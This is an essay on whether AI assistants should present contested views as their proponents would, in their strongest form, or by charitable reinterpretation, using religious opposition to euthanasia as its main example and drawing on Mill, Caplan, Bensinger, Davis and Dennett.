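# How AI assistants should present contested views: as their proponents would, or in their strongest form

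## Three ways to present a view one does not hold

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about abortion, immigration, religion and other matters on which informed people disagree, usually because their values differ. A position on such a matter is a contested view. Often the user does not share the view, and the assistant has to write on behalf of people who are not in the conversation. A rendition is a text in which a model states or argues for a view that someone else holds. The people who hold the view are its proponents, or adherents.

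A user may ask what the other side thinks, ask for an overview of a whole dispute, or make a one-sided request, which is a request to argue for a single position, for example in a speech against a bill. An overview normally calls for a balanced answer, one that gives each main side's case and endorses none. If the user asks "Should euthanasia be legal?" with no instruction about perspective, the response is the model's default answer. Developers can make the default a balanced answer, but it need not be one. These distinctions matter when someone accuses a model of bias, because a speech against euthanasia is appropriate when the user requested one but strange as a response to an open question. A balanced answer can still present views badly, because it contains at least two renditions, and each can be weak or unfaithful to the view's proponents.

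How a model describes a view depends on how its developer trained it. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing, in which adherents, critics and people who have only heard of a view all describe it, in unequal numbers. Developers then tune the model with sample answers and ratings from people or other models, so its tone, hedging and choice of arguments partly reflect what the raters liked. Neither stage by itself includes checking the model's description with people who hold the view.

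An assistant can state a view as its proponents would, build the strongest case for it, or reinterpret it as something more reasonable. These three norms are older than AI assistants, and developers have written mixtures of them into their rules.

### Where the norms come from

The ideological Turing test assesses whether someone can state a view so that its proponents take the statement for one of their own. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed it on the website Econlib (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had told an interviewer that liberals (in the American sense, people on the left) can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot do the reverse. Caplan doubted this, at least among academics, and said it could be tested. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them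 apart. Caplan's version would put him in a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question the group for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

Proponents of the view act as the judges, and contestants do well by closely matching what proponents believe and the reasons they give. A contestant who argued for liberalism better than any real liberal would gain nothing by it, and might even stand out. Caplan also described the test more loosely, as the ability to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". That requires some skill in argument, but the proponents are still the standard. Researchers have since run versions of the test on people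 and on language models.

A steelman is the strongest version of a position that one can build, whether or not its proponents argue that way. The word plays on "straw man", a caricature of an opponent's argument that is easy to knock down. The entry *steel man* in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, traces the term to a 2003 forum post whose author joked that a straw man was so big and strong that he would soon "morph into a steel man". By October 2011 a writer on the forum LessWrong was using it for an improved form of an opponent's argument. In December 2012 the blogger Chana Messinger described steelmanning as going beyond avoiding straw men to answer the strongest argument the other side could make, "even if it's not the one they presented". A steelman therefore need not pass Caplan's test, which requires presenting a view as its proponents would.

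A reader commenting on Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* observed in 2021 that one can steelman either a particular argument or the position itself. Steelmanning an argument means reading each of its steps as generously as possible, which stays fairly close to what proponents say. Someone steelmanning a position is free to defend it with reasons its proponents have never used.

Charitable reinterpretation means reading a statement as meaning something more reasonable than its plain sense. It descends from the principle of charity, which the philosopher Neil Wilson named in the late 1950s while discussing how we work out whom a name refers to. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who says five things about "Caesar", including that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, and was married to Boadicea, the British queen. Wilson argued that we take Charles to mean Julius Caesar because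 that choice makes the largest number of his statements true. W. V. O. Quine turned the idea into a maxim for translators, reproduced on a Lander University philosophy page: if an assertion looks startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference of language.

Wilson and Quine wanted to find out what a speaker means. Wilson's interpreter still concludes that Charles has a false belief about Caesar's marriage. Charitable reinterpretation can go much further when used to present a view to a third party, since it may replace a belief that looks odd with one that doesn't.

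### One view in three versions

Religious opposition to legal euthanasia shows how much the results can differ. In euthanasia a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, and in assisted suicide the patient takes the lethal drug. People in the British debate tend to call both "assisted dying", though the two sides do not agree on the terminology, as Pickering noted in *Religious and non-religious people share objections to assisted suicide* (2019). The choice of term is therefore already part of how the view is presented. Not all believers share this view. When the Nuffield Council on Bioethics surveyed people in England for *Exploring public views on assisted dying* (2024), 30% of Muslim respondents, the group least in favour, supported changing the law to permit assisted dying.

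Suppose that a secular user asks an assistant why religious people oppose legal euthanasia. An answer that follows the holders' own account might run like this:

> Life is a gift from God. We hold it in trust, and it is not ours to end, even to stop suffering. We owe the dying care and company until death comes.

Catholic sources supply nearly every word. The Catholic Truth Society's *What does the Catholic Church teach about assisted suicide?* quotes the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine: "We are stewards, not owners, of the life God has entrusted to us." *Samaritanus Bonus* (2020), a letter on the care of the dying from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, makes the point more sharply. It says that just as we cannot make another person our slave even if they ask for it, we cannot take another's life "even if they request it". The objection therefore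 applies even to a patient who is lucid, well cared for and under no pressure. The letter adds that right reason can recognise the worth of human life and that faith confirms it, so an assistant that wrote "they oppose it simply because God forbids it" would misrepresent these Catholics too.

A steelman for the secular user would look quite different:

> Whatever one believes about God, this law is dangerous. Some patients will ask to die because relatives push them to, or because they fear being a burden. Doctors often misjudge how long a patient has left, and the legal safeguards are too weak to catch every case of pressure.

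This keeps the conclusion that euthanasia should stay illegal, but adds claims about patients, doctors and laws that evidence could support or undermine. It leaves out God and the idea that the prohibition is absolute, since someone who objects only to weak safeguards would not object to euthanasia with strong ones. Such arguments are easy to find. *The use of arguments and justifications in Westminster parliamentary debates* (2024) lists pressure on vulnerable people, abuse, harm to the health system and ever wider eligibility among the arguments that opponents make in the British Parliament.

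This version can reasonably be called strong for its audience, because secular supporters of assisted dying already hold its premises, while they do not already hold those of the Catechism. King's College London's *Assisted dying* (2024), a survey of England and Wales, found that 53% of people who wanted Parliament to legalise assisted dying would still be concerned about patients feeling pressured. Among supporters of legalisation, 55% said they would be likely to change sides if it turned out that someone had been pressured into an assisted death. But the argument's strength depends largely on the choice of audience. For a reader who accepts that life is sacred, the strongest available case may well be the Vatican's comparison with slavery, which improves the religious argument without replacing it.

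The third answer is the charitable reinterpretation:

> Religious opponents' real aim is to protect the weak. When they call life a gift from God, they mean that nobody should be made to feel worthless.

This version also keeps the conclusion and a motive that most readers will respect. It drops the claim that a person has no right to dispose of his or her own life, which is the part a secular reader is most likely to reject. It replaces that claim with an assertion about what the holders have in mind, and this is the important difference from the steelman. An assistant can offer the argument from safeguards as a good argument without saying who believes it. An assistant that uses the word "really" makes a factual claim about the holders, who can contradict it.

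Actual religious opponents can use more than one of these versions. Spencer (2025), in *How much have your religious views influenced your decision?*, a report for the Christian think tank Theos, describes how Shabana Mahmood, then Britain's Lord Chancellor, opposed an assisted dying bill in November 2024. Mahmood told the *Times* that "as a Muslim" she had an unshakeable belief in the sanctity of human life. In a letter to her constituents, she argued that a right to die for some could become a duty to die for others, and that predictions of life expectancy are often inaccurate. Her statement to the *Times* fits the first version above, and her letter is close to the second.

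Observers disagree about why religious opponents of assisted dying use secular arguments. The National Secular Society's *Evidence and compassion should trump dogma in assisted dying debate* (2021) argues that they increasingly talk about slippery slopes because appeals to the sanctity of life carry little weight in a secular society. During the 2024 debate the broadcaster Esther Rantzen, who was campaigning for the bill, asked religious members of Parliament to be honest about their "real motivation". She suspected that theology lay behind their concern for the weak, which reverses the charitable reading that finds a concern for the weak behind the theology. Spencer rejects the choice between the two. In his account, a policy argument rests on principles, which rest on an understanding of the human person, which in turn rests on a philosophy. An argument is religious because of that foundation,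 whatever words it uses. If he is right, Mahmood's worry about pressure can be both sincere and religious, and an assistant does not need to decide which of her reasons is the real one.

### Where the norms part

An assistant that aims only at fidelity must still decide whose version of a view to present. The Vatican's letter, a minister's letter to constituents and a churchgoer's remark to a pollster are all statements by holders of the view, and they differ. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics first invited the 277 opponents in its sample, religious or not, to explain their view in their own words. Religious reasons came up in 22% of the answers, the sanctity of life in 20% and pressure on vulnerable people in 11%. The Council then asked respondents to score seven listed reasons out of ten. The same opponents scored safeguarding highest, at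 8.17, and "my religious and/or moral beliefs" lowest, at 7.36. The gap is small and all the scores are high, so the results hardly prove that religion matters little to them, but they do show that people readily endorse reasons they would not have volunteered. In the King's College London survey, 72% of 306 opponents rated the risk of pressure a very important reason, the highest figure for any item, but the list included no explicitly religious reason, so an assistant that relied on it would leave religion out of its answer.

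What people say unprompted about their own view can mislead, though it would be reasonable to give it the most weight. *What does Christian theology contribute to the assisted dying debate?* includes a clergyman's account of being caught unprepared by the subject and giving practical points about care for the vulnerable, the slippery slope and the changing role of doctors. A non-Christian beside him then asked, "You're a man of the cloth: what about God?" He answered that life is a gift from God. A summary based only on his first reply would report his words accurately but omit what he most wanted to defend.

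The three norms also differ in who judges the result. Proponents have to judge an ideological Turing test because other people may be easier to fool. A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool fellow liberals much more easily than conservatives. A secular user who finds the first version above a convincing portrait of Catholics could be fooled in the same way. Anyone who can compare arguments can judge a steelman, and proponents have no special standing, although the judgment depends on which premises the judge accepts. In charitable reinterpretation, the interpreter decides what counts as reasonable, and it is unclear what happens when someone who holds the view says that the interpretation is not what they meant.

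The underlying disagreement is about what the reader needs. Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" but would not make it a standard part of most arguments. A commenter on the post replied that in philosophy one mainly wants to know which conclusions are correct, and only secondarily what an author really thinks. Both can be right about different users. Someone deciding how to vote on a euthanasia bill has reason to want the best arguments on each side, whoever makes them. A hospice nurse with a devout patient needs to know what the patient believes. A legislator who hopes to win over religious opponents with better safeguards also needs to know what those opponents believe. From the steelman alone, the legislator would expect the opposition to fade once the safeguards were good enough, but the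 Vatican's letter strongly suggests that it would not.

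## The case for presenting views as their proponents would

People who want to predict what others will do, or bargain with them, need to know the reasons those others act on. A campaigner for gun licensing might offer gun owners a shorter form, but that will change nothing if they object to the government holding a list of them at all. The legislator who offers religious opponents of euthanasia better safeguards makes the same kind of mistake. If an assistant had told the campaigner that gun owners object to the paperwork, because that argument sounded more reasonable, it would have done harm, however well it made the argument.

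People who hold a view can also check whether an assistant has presented it faithfully. Gun owners, for example, can read a paragraph about their view and say whether it matches what they believe and what it leaves out. A developer can use their answers to learn when a model has misrepresented a view. It is much harder to tell that an argument is not the strongest one available, because nobody may have thought of a better one yet.

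### Mill's two demands

The best-known argument for hearing a view from the people who hold it comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill is discussing people whose opinions are true. He says students of geometry can learn the proofs without ever hearing an objection, because in mathematics all the argument is on one side. In morals, religion and politics, however, he estimates that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for a rival one. He argues that people who cannot answer the rival case, or do not know what it is, have no ground for preferring their own view and should suspend judgment, though he thinks most of them follow authority or inclination instead.

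Mill says it is not enough for such people to hear the rival case from their own teachers, who will state it in their own way and attach refutations. Learners must be able to hear the arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them in earnest. In the next sentence, Mill adds that learners must know the arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

Mill demands that we hear a view from people who believe it, and that we hear it in its most persuasive form. He treats these two demands as one because he pictures believers who "do their very utmost" for their opinion, and such people will usually argue for it persuasively. But a sincere believer may argue badly, and a barrister can argue well for a client she privately thinks is in the wrong. Mill himself separates the demands a few lines later, when he accepts strong arguments that no believer has made. If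 an important truth has no opponents, he writes, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments "which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up".

Defenders of the steelman can therefore quote this passage as readily as defenders of fidelity. But Mill's order of preference favours fidelity, because he turns to the devil's advocate only when real opponents are missing, and abortion and immigration have plenty. His distrust of intermediaries also applies to an AI assistant, which is not one of the "persons who actually believe" and may well put a rebuttal beside each argument. An assistant can come closer to meeting his demand that arguments be heard from believers by quoting proponents and keeping to arguments they defend in earnest. But Mill's learner is testing an opinion, and a typical but feeble argument does little to test it.

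### What someone believes is a factual question

Rob Bensinger has a different purpose, which is to understand other people accurately. In his 2022 post *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (ITT stands for ideological Turing test), he treats "What belief does this person have?" as a factual question. He argues that people who steelman slip into treating it as a game in which fairness requires giving every player points, with more points for more credible views. They may find a better argument but answer the question less accurately. If they replace a mistaken belief with a sounder one, they also find it harder to notice the mistake and to understand what the person does next.

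Bensinger would organise most arguments around learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests, and looking for cruxes. A crux is a point that would change the mind of one or both people if it turned out differently. It has to be something the person believes, so evidence that licensing forms take only five minutes does not address a crux for a gun owner who objects to the register.

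Bensinger also narrows the test to whether someone understands a view well enough to describe its holders' beliefs and reasoning correctly, regardless of whether they can imitate speech patterns or jargon. In Caplan's chat room, a contestant might lose by using the wrong slang or win by mimicry. The distinction matters for language models because they can easily pick up a group's vocabulary, so sounding like a libertarian is weak evidence that a model has libertarian reasoning right. By Bensinger's standard, an account in flat, neutral prose can be perfectly faithful, and filling an account with Bible verses doesn't make it so.

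Bensinger quotes two people whose views others have steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He tries instead to address the most important premises behind someone's most important decisions, which is a useful rule for deciding what a short rendition should include. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong, would allow a steelman in conversation if the speaker presents it as their own and is ready to hear that the exact argument matters to the other person's later conclusions. The exact argument often does matter. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty because courts convict innocent people may accept it where the evidence of guilt is overwhelming, while someone who thinks the state should never kill a prisoner will not.

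Karnofsky and Yudkowsky are unusually articulate, and their own arguments are probably better than critics' attempts to improve them. Yudkowsky suggests this when he says that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". When people have thought less about their views, critics' versions may well be better.

### Understanding opponents in a democracy

In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), Michael Hannon argues that public debate can be valuable if it helps citizens understand one another. Many political theorists defend debate because they think it leads citizens towards true beliefs. Hannon doubts this, noting that people reason worse when an issue touches their identity and that like-minded groups often become more extreme by talking. On his account, to understand why a man called Harris voted for Donald Trump, we have to work out what Harris found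 desirable about that goal and recognise it as good from his point of view, though we do not have to agree with him.

Hannon adopts Caplan's test, under the name "political Turing test", to check whether we have succeeded. A Democrat who explains that Republicans voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would fail it. Hannon concedes that the test is imperfect, but thinks it stops partisans from idly claiming to understand the other side. He is less strict than Caplan about who judges and allows a neutral judge, which gives up much of the protection that comes from asking the people described.

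Hannon expects two main benefits. People should become less hostile, because it is easy to feel contempt for views one does not understand. Debate should then improve, because people with different outlooks can learn from each other only if they get along. He has not tested this himself, but he cites an experiment by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues in which empathy towards outsiders increased after citizens discussed immigration in like-minded or mixed groups. The discussions took about four hours, with trained moderators and written rules about respect, so the conditions were very different from reading a few paragraphs on a phone. Hannon also mentions a possible drawback. The political scientist Diana Mutz found that people who encounter opposing views tend to become less active in politics, and he leaves open whether that would be bad.

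Trying to see things from another person's point of view can also go wrong. Hannon warns that people who fail to make sense of a view may conclude that it makes no sense. Scudder (2014) objects to empathy-based accounts of democracy in general, arguing that we are unable to empathise with the people who differ from us most. Their views are presumably the ones that most need explaining.

Both worries are about imagination, and psychologists have found that imagination is a poor way to learn what someone thinks. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), report 25 experiments in which participants judged, for example, a stranger's emotions from a face, whether someone was lying, or which activities a spouse would prefer. The researchers told some participants to imagine themselves in the other person's position. About two-thirds of people in a separate survey expected this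 to help, but it made participants' guesses less self-centred without making them more accurate overall, and it occasionally made participants more confident. In the final experiment, participants who learned the other person's perspective through conversation became more accurate. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley similarly advises sides in a conflict to ask and listen, because imagining each other's point of view may polarise them further.

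Most of these tasks had little to do with politics, but Eyal and colleagues' explanation should apply there too. They argue that people imagine another mind by drawing on what they already believe about it, and that they need new information to correct those beliefs. A faithful account of a view can supply that information, but a steelman built on the reader's own premises supplies much less of it, because it mostly rearranges what the reader already accepts.

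### Whose version to give

An assistant that presents a view as its proponents would has to choose which proponents to follow, as the Vatican's letter and the churchgoer's remark to a pollster showed. It usually has to choose between the typical adherent, the expert and the official body.

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes an extreme gap between doctrine and practice. Churches teach that if someone takes your cloak you should give him your coat as well, and Christians sincerely say they believe this. Yet Mill thinks scarcely one in a thousand tests his conduct against such maxims, and the rest follow the custom of their nation, class or denomination. Even the very devout, he says, tend to get their active beliefs from Calvin, Knox or someone else nearer to them in character than Christ. The gap he describes is familiar, though Mill was being polemical and had no survey to support his figure.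 An assistant that summarised the Sermon on the Mount would report official doctrine correctly but poorly predict how a congregation responds to theft.

Anyone who runs an ideological Turing test also has to choose which proponents to use. Caplan asked for liberals with doctorates in social science, so a contestant who repeated what most liberal voters say would probably lose. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, instead recruited people from opposite sides of three British controversies.

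The usual reply is that the reader's purpose can settle which version to present. A candidate who wants to know how a congregation will vote needs the typical version, preferably with an estimate of how many members hold it. Someone negotiating with a conference of bishops needs the official one. A student who follows Mill's advice and tests an opinion against its rivals needs the version given by the rivals' most capable defenders. They meet Mill's two demands, since they believe the view and do their utmost for it, but an assistant should not present their version as what most adherents think. If the request doesn't make the purpose clear, the assistant can say whose version it is giving and where adherents disagree. One short sentence can be enough, such as "Catholic teaching forbids contraception, though many Catholics use it."

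Having proponents check an account of their view works less well when they disagree about who counts as a proponent. Feminists who disagree about transgender rights sometimes deny that the other camp is feminist at all, and a judge from one camp may reject an account of feminism that the other would accept. Proponents can check an account only if it is clear which of them it describes.

### When the reasons are poor

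A faithful account may also repeat bad arguments. A commenter on *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad* wrote that some people are stupid, and that one can pass an ideological Turing test for their views by sneering at the other side. The commenter thought most people have a good argument or two and ignore everything that points the other way.

The objection has some force because readers expect little of their opponents' arguments. In *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found that participants thought their opponents less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their views. The more strongly participants believed this, the more likely they were to say that those opponents lacked intelligence and moral character. An assistant that faithfully reports a weak argument may confirm such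 a reader's low opinion of the other side.

Defenders of fidelity can answer that a poor reason is still useful information. If most supporters of rent control in a city have never considered its effect on new building, a reader who hopes to change their minds learns where to start. Yudkowsky, quoted by Bensinger, adds that it is false to pretend people have a good argument when they do not, and that anyone who can think of a better one should offer it without attributing it to them. An assistant can follow this advice by giving the proponents' reasons first, then adding a stronger argument and noting that few of them make it. It still has to decide what to do when a poor reason is a false factual claim, since a faithful report would repeat the error.

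A harder version of the objection is that people may be wrong about their own reasons. Another commenter on Bensinger's post thought that someone who passes the test understands a person's views but not the motives behind them, because most of us are bad at introspection. Hannon accepts that motives can be hidden, but he follows the philosopher Hilary Kornblith in replying that a single widespread influence, such as class interest, may shape a whole dispute. In that case, he argues, we could understand people's motives without knowing them individually.

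That reply does not help an assistant that is trying to be faithful. Few opponents of a wealth tax would accept "they are protecting their class interests" as a statement of their view, and it closely resembles the answers that Hannon himself says would fail the test. It seems better for the assistant to report the reasons people give, and to discuss hidden motives only when a reader asks what causes people to hold the view. However, stated reasons will sometimes predict behaviour badly, so the argument from prediction is weaker than it first appears.

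### Whether a reader gets the benefit

Another difficulty for Hannon's hope of reducing hostility is that, in much of the relevant research, people do something laborious, such as arguing for a position they reject. Someone who only reads an assistant's account does not do this work and may not get the benefit.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned Caplan's test into a game for 203 students at an American university. The students stated their positions on issues such as abortion, affirmative action and mask rules, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to argue for their own position or the opposite one. Fifty students only wrote arguments. The other 153 prepared for 25 minutes and then debated another student for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat. The two students in each debate held the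 same position, but one had to pretend otherwise. Other participants judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and the main bonus went only to students who were both persuasive and believable.

The researchers measured the students' stance on a five-point scale, and their feelings towards people on the other side of the issue on a "thermometer" running from cold to warm. They took both measurements beforehand, straight afterwards, and about two weeks later. Students who wrote for the opposite side initially moved 0.91 points towards it, and two weeks later were still 0.73 points from where they had started. For debaters who argued the opposite side, the shifts were 0.61 and 0.50 points.

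Feelings towards opponents changed differently. About 60% of the opposite-side writers felt warmer towards their opponents straight afterwards. At the follow-up only 38% did, and the average change was no longer distinguishable from zero. Among opposite-side debaters, the share was in the mid-40s at first and near half later, and the average improvement lasted.

The evidence for a difference between writing and debate is weak. The debates took place in 2023 and early 2024, while the writing sessions took place in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election. Only 13 students who wrote for the opposite side completed the follow-up. Gamba and colleagues also could not show that, two weeks later, arguing the other side had improved students' feelings more than arguing their own.

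Students whose renditions the judges found authentic did not reliably change more than the others, and the researchers conclude that preparation and engagement matter more than performance. This is a problem for anyone who recommends faithful renditions as a cure for hostility.

The other result concerns students who argued their own side in a debate. They are the closest match in the experiment to an assistant's readers, because they heard the case for the other side from someone who did not believe it and did not have to make that case themselves. Immediately after the debate, they had moved 0.18 points towards the other side, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and their feelings showed no detectable change. Unlike readers, they were also arguing back, and no group in the experiment only read.

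Evidence about reading is more encouraging, though it does not clearly favour presenting views as their proponents would. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found that people thought better of their opponents after being exposed to arguments for the opposing position, without having to argue it themselves. But their hypothesis was about *compelling* reasons, so a steelman might work as well or better. People who think better of their opponents also may not become more open to changing their minds. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning*, found that people who kept their position after considering many reasons on both sides often became more confident in it.

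Taking an opponent's perspective can also make people less open to his view. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments by Rhia Catapano and two colleagues, the first with 484 Reddit users. Each participant wrote an argument that a supposed partner with the opposite view of universal health care might give. Half of them also had to reflect on the partner's intentions and picture his life, and they were less receptive to his view afterward than the rest. Catapano's explanation is that they wrote plausible arguments that appealed to the partner's values but not their own. When the partner seemed to share participants' values, taking his perspective made them more open.

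A faithful account of a view held by people with different values will often have the same feature, and may leave its reader unmoved. This is a serious objection to fidelity if the aim is to make readers more sympathetic. It is a much weaker one if they need to know what someone thinks, because the participants who became more accurate in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues did so by getting information from the other person. The campaigner for gun licensing can learn that gun owners object mainly to the register without feeling any warmer towards them.

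## The case for presenting views in their strongest form

Readers who are deciding what to believe need to see the best arguments for a view, because they have good grounds for rejecting it only if those arguments fail. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new nuclear power station. A resident who leans towards yes asks an assistant for the case against, and most opponents in the town talk about Chernobyl. If the assistant reports this faithfully, the resident can answer that nobody proposes to build a reactor of that design. But refuting one argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. The resident still knows very little about how to vote, because the same money might buy more clean electricity elsewhere.

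An accurate account of a view can still help a reader dismiss it too early. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey (2014) describe the "weak man", in which a critic defeats the weakest argument the other side really makes and treats the whole view as defeated. Their example is a critic of locavores, people who favour locally grown food. Locavores argue that local farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, saves fuel on transport and supports the local economy. The critic misquotes no one, but shows only that the fuel savings are tiny and then calls the whole movement ludicrous. Aikin and Casey think people have good reason to regularly improve their opponents' arguments, because the truth emerges best from argument with a strong opponent. If no such opponent is available, they would construct one, much as Mill would call in a devil's advocate.

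### Davis's reply to Bensinger

Bensinger called steelmanning a niche skill and wanted people to organise arguments partly around passing each other's ideological Turing tests. Zack M. Davis (2024) argues the opposite in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. The test measures how well someone understands another person's model of the world, and Davis is usually more interested in the world itself. He admits that he could not pass as an advocate of Islam or extrasensory perception. He considers this a real gap in his knowledge, but he already has strong reasons to doubt both and does not have time to fill it. He also does not want critics to have to pass a test on his views before criticising him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

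Davis argues that a selfish truth-seeker will repair other people's arguments without being told to. If someone's criticism of his ideas is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns something only by repairing it. He compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's or language model's suggested improvement to his code with changes of his own. Programmers do this so routinely that they have no special name for it. He also quotes Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that if you want to produce truth, "you will fix your opponents' arguments for them".

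Repairs to an argument about immigration or abortion are harder to check than repairs to code. A programmer can run the repaired code to see whether it works, and the colleague who suggested the code can see exactly what changed. Without such checks, people may make an argument worse while believing they have improved it. Davis concedes that this happens and calls the ideological Turing test a "crucial remedy" when it does. He still considers the remedy niche, because he thinks anyone who needs it often should find better people to talk to.

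Davis has in mind two truth-seekers who can correct each other, whereas a user who asks an assistant what vegans believe is asking about people who are not there to object. One commenter on his post suggested using steelmanning for positions and the ideological Turing test for people one wants to persuade or work with. The wording of a question often shows which a user needs, since "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is about a position and "Why has my daughter become a vegan?" is about a person.

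### Addison's dog and cat

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *In favor of steelmanning*, JP Addison (2023) also defends the practice as a way to learn. Addison argues that other people know useful things but build their arguments from different starting points, so it can be hard to learn from them. In the post's example, a friend notices that Addison is sad and recommends getting a dog, but Addison doesn't much like dogs. Trying to pass the friend's ideological Turing test would mean dwelling on how joyful dogs are, which Addison would find unconvincing. But the friend also mentions that the dog lies beside them and makes the house feel less empty. By concentrating on that, Addison realises that a cat would be a good idea.

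The steelman in this example gave Addison a useful idea, but the friend did not recommend a cat. If someone asked an assistant why the friend had suggested a dog, an answer about cats would be wrong. Addison would accept this, and advises people to think of a steelman as "fanfiction of your idea" and to make clear that it is their own version. Addison would also stay closer to the ideological Turing test during a conversation and save the steelman for afterwards.

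A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *in favor of steelmanning* asked why anyone who finds an argument weak should improve it when they could look up a stronger version. For an assistant, looking it up is usually better. Its training text probably includes the best published defenses of most well-known views, and some assistants can also search for them. The resident worried about the power station could then get an argument that a real opponent has worked out and defended against objections. Using a published argument also removes much of the conflict with fidelity, as long as the assistant does not suggest that most opponents in the town argue that way.

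### Whether one can strengthen a view one cannot state

Readers of Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman ideas they did not understand, which would mean that passing the ideological Turing test has to come first. Davis agreed about extreme cases, and said people who would do very badly on the test should say "I don't get it" and leave the argument alone. But he thinks understanding is usually a matter of degree, and that someone with ordinary reading comprehension can often get something valuable out of an argument they could never have written.

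Another reader explained how this can go wrong even when everyone reads carefully. Suppose someone holds a position for five reasons. They leave out one because it seems too obvious to mention and two because they are complicated, and they state the other two imperfectly. A reader slightly misunderstands those two and improves the misunderstood versions. The result may be weaker than what the person could have said, and nothing in the process alerts the reader to this.

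Some defenders of steelmanning do not mind if it misrepresents a view. A reply to the post *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test* describes steelmanning as a way of taking inspiration from something that looks bad or useless, without trying to understand it accurately. That is a sound defence of private brainstorming, where a misunderstanding does little harm and may even produce a good idea. It does not work well for an assistant, because a reader who asks for the best case for a view will judge the view by the answer. An assistant that missed the Catholic idea of stewardship might strengthen the case against euthanasia by adding that many patients who ask to die later change their minds. The reader would conclude that the Church has nothing to say about a patient whose mind is settled, though *Samaritanus Bonus* addresses exactly that patient. Addison's own remark that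 passing the test can make a later steelman stronger suggests that an assistant should state the view faithfully and then improve it.

### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that critics first restate a view faithfully but better than its holder did, so clearly, vividly and fairly that the other person says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." They should then list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything they learned from the other person. Only then may they offer a rebuttal. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reproduces these four steps from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*.

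Dennett named the rules after the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport, but he wrote them from memory of letters he had since lost. In a footnote quoted on the wiki page *Rapoport's Rules*, he traces them to Rapoport's work of 1960 and 1961, where Rapoport credits the first rule to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Rapoport wanted people to state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction, which is close to an ideological Turing test. Dennett asks for more, because he wants a restatement that opponents wish they had thought of themselves. His version is in effect a hybrid norm, under which people should improve an argument, but only in ways its proponents accept.

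The hybrid norm can work very well for religious opposition to euthanasia. An assistant that started from "life is a gift from God, and it is not ours to end" could add the Vatican's comparison between consenting to euthanasia and consenting to slavery. Many Catholics who have never read the Vatican's letter would probably welcome the comparison. It also strengthens the argument for a secular reader, who most likely agrees that consent doesn't justify slavery and now has to explain why it should justify ending a patient's life.

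The hybrid norm fails for the argument from safeguards. A Catholic may accept every claim in that argument and still reject it as a statement of her view, but many secular readers find it the stronger argument. An assistant following the norm would have to leave it out or present it separately as an argument that other opponents make, so the part of the answer that describes the Catholic view may not give the reader the strongest case.

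Proponents can also accept an improved argument too easily. A campaigner may welcome any argument that brings in votes, and the opponents of assisted dying whom the Nuffield Council surveyed readily endorsed reasons they had not volunteered. If proponents like an argument, that shows they are willing to use it, but not that they hold their view because of it. A stricter test would be to ask whether they would change their minds if the argument turned out to be wrong. The Catholic would still oppose assisted dying if the argument about safeguards failed, but might well reconsider if the one about stewardship did.

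It is hard to know how often outsiders meet Dennett's standard. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett says of the grateful response, "You can't always get that but you can try." His favourite success is a letter from Robert Kane, whose theory of free will he had criticised in a draft chapter. Kane called the treatment of his view generally fair, "far more so than one usually gets from critics", and said it conveyed the view's complexity. Kane praised the chapter's fidelity highly, but he did not say that Dennett had put the theory better than he had himself. Others whose views Dennett treated this way responded less cordially.

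A comment on the LessWrong post *steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* describes an exercise that comes close to a direct test of whether people prefer an opponent's case for their view to their own. Peter Boghossian, a philosopher who stages public conversations about divisive issues, asks two people on opposite sides to write down the best reason for their view and then guess what the other wrote. The guesses are usually wrong. Boghossian then asks whether the guess is better than the real reason, and the commenter cannot remember anyone saying yes. This is one viewer's recollection, and people may be reluctant to admit in public that an opponent gave a better reason. Still, it suggests that developers should not assume people will like a model's improvements to their views.

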